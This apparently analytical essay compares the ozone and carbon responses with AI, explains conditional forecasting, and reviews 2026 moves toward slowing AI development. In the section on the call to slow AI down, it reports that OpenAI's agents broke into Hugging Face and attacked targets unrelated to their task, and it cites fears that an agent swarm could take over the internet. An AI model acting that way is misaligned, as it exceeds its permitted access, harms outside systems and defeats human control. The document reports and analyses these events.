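
### Ozone and carbon

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. World production fell for several years, then rose again as manufacturers used more CFCs in refrigeration, foam and electronics. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed to cut CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, and they soon strengthened the agreement to require a complete phase-out.

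Countries have since eliminated about 99% of the controlled substances. In 2009 a team led by NASA scientists calculated that if CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year, the world would have lost about two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. Countries reacted in time to prevent that, but CFCs stay in the air for decades, so scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover fully until the 2060s.

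A forecaster who extended the CFC trend in 1974 would have been wrong, as Schubert's argument suggests. It would also have been wrong to see production falling around 1980 and conclude that people had dealt with the problem. The first reaction reduced one use of CFCs, but growth in other uses then offset that reduction.

The reaction to carbon emissions has been slower and only partial. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to more than 37 billion in 2024. Growth did slow, from roughly 3% a year in the 2000s to under 1% a year in the decade to 2024. Extending the 3% trend from 2010 would have given about 50 billion tonnes for 2024, so extrapolation was too pessimistic here as well. But warming depends on the total carbon dioxide emitted over time, so the danger keeps growing even when annual emissions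 are flat.

CFCs were easier to give up than fossil fuels because a few companies made most of them and could sell substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join rather than leave the cuts to others. Fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy, and countries that keep burning them face no comparable penalty.

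The table applies Schubert's five conditions, and the sixth, to both cases and to AI. The entries are judgements.

| Condition that favours sleepwalking | Ozone | Carbon | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger comes too fast | No | No | Quite possibly |
| It is hard to observe | Until 1985 | Partly | Yes, since companies hold most of the evidence |
| Other concerns seem more pressing | Not for long | Yes | Often |
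| Conflict or free-riding | Limited by trade rules | Yes | Yes, between companies and between countries |
| The problem is harder than it seemed | No | Partly | Unknown |
| Some people gain from delay | Until substitutes were ready | Yes | Yes |

The biggest difference between the CFC and AI trends is their speed. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and the Montreal Protocol. At 3% growth a year, CFC production doubles in about 23 years, so governments took a little over half a doubling time to agree. METR's time horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. To react as quickly to AI, relative to the speed of the trend, governments would have to act within two months.

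### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A forecast can be wrong because people believed it and acted on it. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if nobody acts and a 20% chance if people take precautions. Suppose also that people will take precautions only if a forecast frightens them.

| Published forecast | What people do | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Take precautions | 20% |
| 20% | Nothing | 60% |

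Both forecasts are wrong. Each would have been right if the forecaster had not published it and people had acted as they did after the other forecast. The 60% forecast is still much better to publish, because publishing it cuts the risk by two-thirds.

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, an essay on the blog Unfolding Atlas, uses this problem to explain why climate scientists often sound more alarmed in the media than in their papers. If the scientists accounted for what governments will probably do, they might reduce the worry that leads governments to act.

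A comment on the essay points out that an accurate forecast is often still possible. If people's response grows smoothly with the forecast, some forecast will remain accurate after it is published. For example, suppose the risk is 60% minus two-thirds of the forecast. A forecast of 36% lowers the risk by 24 percentage points, to 36%. No such forecast exists if people do nothing below some threshold and take every precaution above it. Even when one exists, finding it requires knowing how people will react, which is usually the hardest part.

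The essay's own remedy is a conditional forecast: 60% if nobody takes precautions, 20% if people do. Publishing it may change which of the two situations arises, but both numbers can still be right. Readers can also see how much the precautions would achieve. The forecaster can add the chance that people will act. If that is 70%, the overall risk is

0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 60% = 32%

The overall figure is still open to self-defeat, because publishing the forecast may change the 70%.

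The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a disaster and 0 for none. Lower scores are better. A conditional forecast is scored only if its condition came true. Suppose people take precautions and no disaster follows. The 20% forecast of disaster with precautions scores 0.2² = 0.04, and the 60% forecast of disaster without them isn't scored. The 70% forecast that people would act is scored separately, at 0.3² = 0.09. An unconditional 60% forecast of disaster would score 0.36, even though it may have been the reason people acted. Over many such cases, with disasters in a fifth of them, the conditional forecasts would average 0.16 and the unconditional ones 0.32.

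A conditional forecast works only if the forecaster defines the condition in advance, with a deadline and a way to settle disputes. For example, a forecaster could replace "if governments take AI seriously", which is too vague to score, with "if the United States requires outside testing by law before July 2027".

One remaining problem is that a forecaster can make a wild claim about a case that is unlikely to happen, and the claim will probably never be tested. The best check is independent evidence about that case, such as the chemistry behind the NASA team's calculation. Another problem is that people tend to act when a danger is already serious. Towns with flood walls may flood more often than towns without them, because the towns that build walls are the ones next to rivers. A forecaster who gives a 20% risk if people act therefore has to state whether that is the risk across all cases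 where people act, or what the risk would become if they acted in this one.

### The call to slow AI down

The first clear decision to slow down in 2026 came from OpenAI, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence that its models were behaving as intended. OpenAI had early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety rules. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 18 August that model progress was now "extremely rapid", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026).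 OpenAI acted alone, though Altman thought the whole industry should coordinate on safety standards.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called on everyone to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a fanatically devoted group, attacking targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet.

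Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have. Anthropic immediately committed to this step, which includes giving the evaluators desks, badges and company laptops, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, which may require government waivers from competition law. Third, governments would seek a global arrangement, for which Amodei suggested a "speed limit" on AI's self-improvement (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*).

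Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but he was not asking anyone to stop training models, and he expected progress to still feel fast. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

Several rivals agreed within hours. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Altman promised OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, and Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026) also names Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as an opponent. Support was still much broader than in 2023, when neither Amodei nor Altman signed an open letter calling for a six-month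 pause. Amodei says a pause made little sense then because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models.

### The accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee everything. The accord adds no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

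The accord leaves each company a good deal of freedom. It names no common auditor and no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met officials and agreed on those listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place. The companies only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

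The Paris Call of 9 November covers more countries but fewer of the largest developers. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine companies and nine governments, the new ones being Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on both lists. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

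Developers that signed the declaration promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to build ways to shut a model down, including during training. These shutdown mechanisms could make a later slowdown easier, but the declaration sets no deadline and no level of danger at which a company must use them. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor quoted in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, did not object to the text but expected it to fail unless regulators followed it up.

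Statements, commitments and changes in activity are easy to run together in a list of this length, so the table separates them.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind | Direct effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses some training and holds back its largest run | Change in activity | Some delay at one company |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown and rivals agree | Statement | None |
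| 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI promise access for evaluators | Commitment | None, but could verify a later slowdown |
| Late September | OpenAI delays another model over safety concerns | Change in activity | A later release |
| 29 September | White House accord | Voluntary commitment | None |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Voluntary commitment | None |
| 3 December | Dates for the accord | Commitment with deadlines | None |

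One company made both changes in activity, and the larger one came before Amodei's call. None of the commitments limits how fast a company may improve its models.

### Two readings of the autumn

One interpretation is that a reaction has begun but will take time to affect the trend. OpenAI adopted stricter security despite significant costs and delays to its research. It acted within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, which is fast even compared with a 3.6-month doubling time. The response to ozone depletion also began with partial measures, years before there was an enforceable treaty.

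The lack of a slowdown in the data is weak evidence against this reading. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but METR's assessment ended on 29 October, less than seven weeks after Amodei's essay, and some of the models it covered had finished training before he published. A two-week pause would leave the time horizon less than 10% shorter than without one, a difference far too small to see in METR's measurements. With about six new models a year, it could take a year to detect even that the pace of improvement had halved.

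The other reading is that the trend has continued despite the reaction, as growth in other uses of CFCs made up for the ban on sprays. Companies have added evaluators, monitors and auditors while continuing to develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. If OpenAI's total computing power grows threefold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of its spending, two months of growth would cover a 20% increase. The four largest technology companies also raised their capital spending plans in October.

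Race models give reason to doubt that companies will slow down voluntarily, which is why Amodei's second and third steps depend on coordination. The heads of several leading developers support the slowdown, but companies that disagree can keep going, and so can Chinese developers.

The slowdown Amodei wants is also large. If models would reach a critical level of capability in a year at the present pace, developers would have to halve their pace immediately to gain one extra year. At Anthropic, halving the pace would only undo the acceleration METR measured.

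So far the second reading fits the evidence on pace better, while the first fits the evidence on oversight, since companies have promised more access and checks than they had accepted before. Better oversight could lead to a slowdown, because an outside evaluator who can see training runs could confirm that a rival has held one back. But evaluators can also make a slowdown seem less necessary if companies treat a favourable report as permission to continue.

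Forecasters can allow for both possibilities by stating their conditions. The AI Futures Project's 2027 date for a Superhuman AI Researcher assumes no deliberate slowdown. A complete conditional forecast would also give a date for the case with a slowdown and the probability of that case. It would also define a slowdown, for example as at least three leading developers each holding back a major training run for three months in 2027, with confirmation from outside evaluators. A rise in METR's doubling time wouldn't be enough to show a deliberate slowdown, since a shortage of chips could also cause it.

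Amodei's warning about the swarm is harder to test. He wrote that it "could be capable" of taking over the internet by September 2027 at the latest, so he could be right even if no takeover happens. Testers would have to measure the swarm's ability on an isolated network. The accord's deadlines will be easy to check, but even full compliance won't show which of the two readings is right, because the auditors are there to examine safety controls, not the speed of development.
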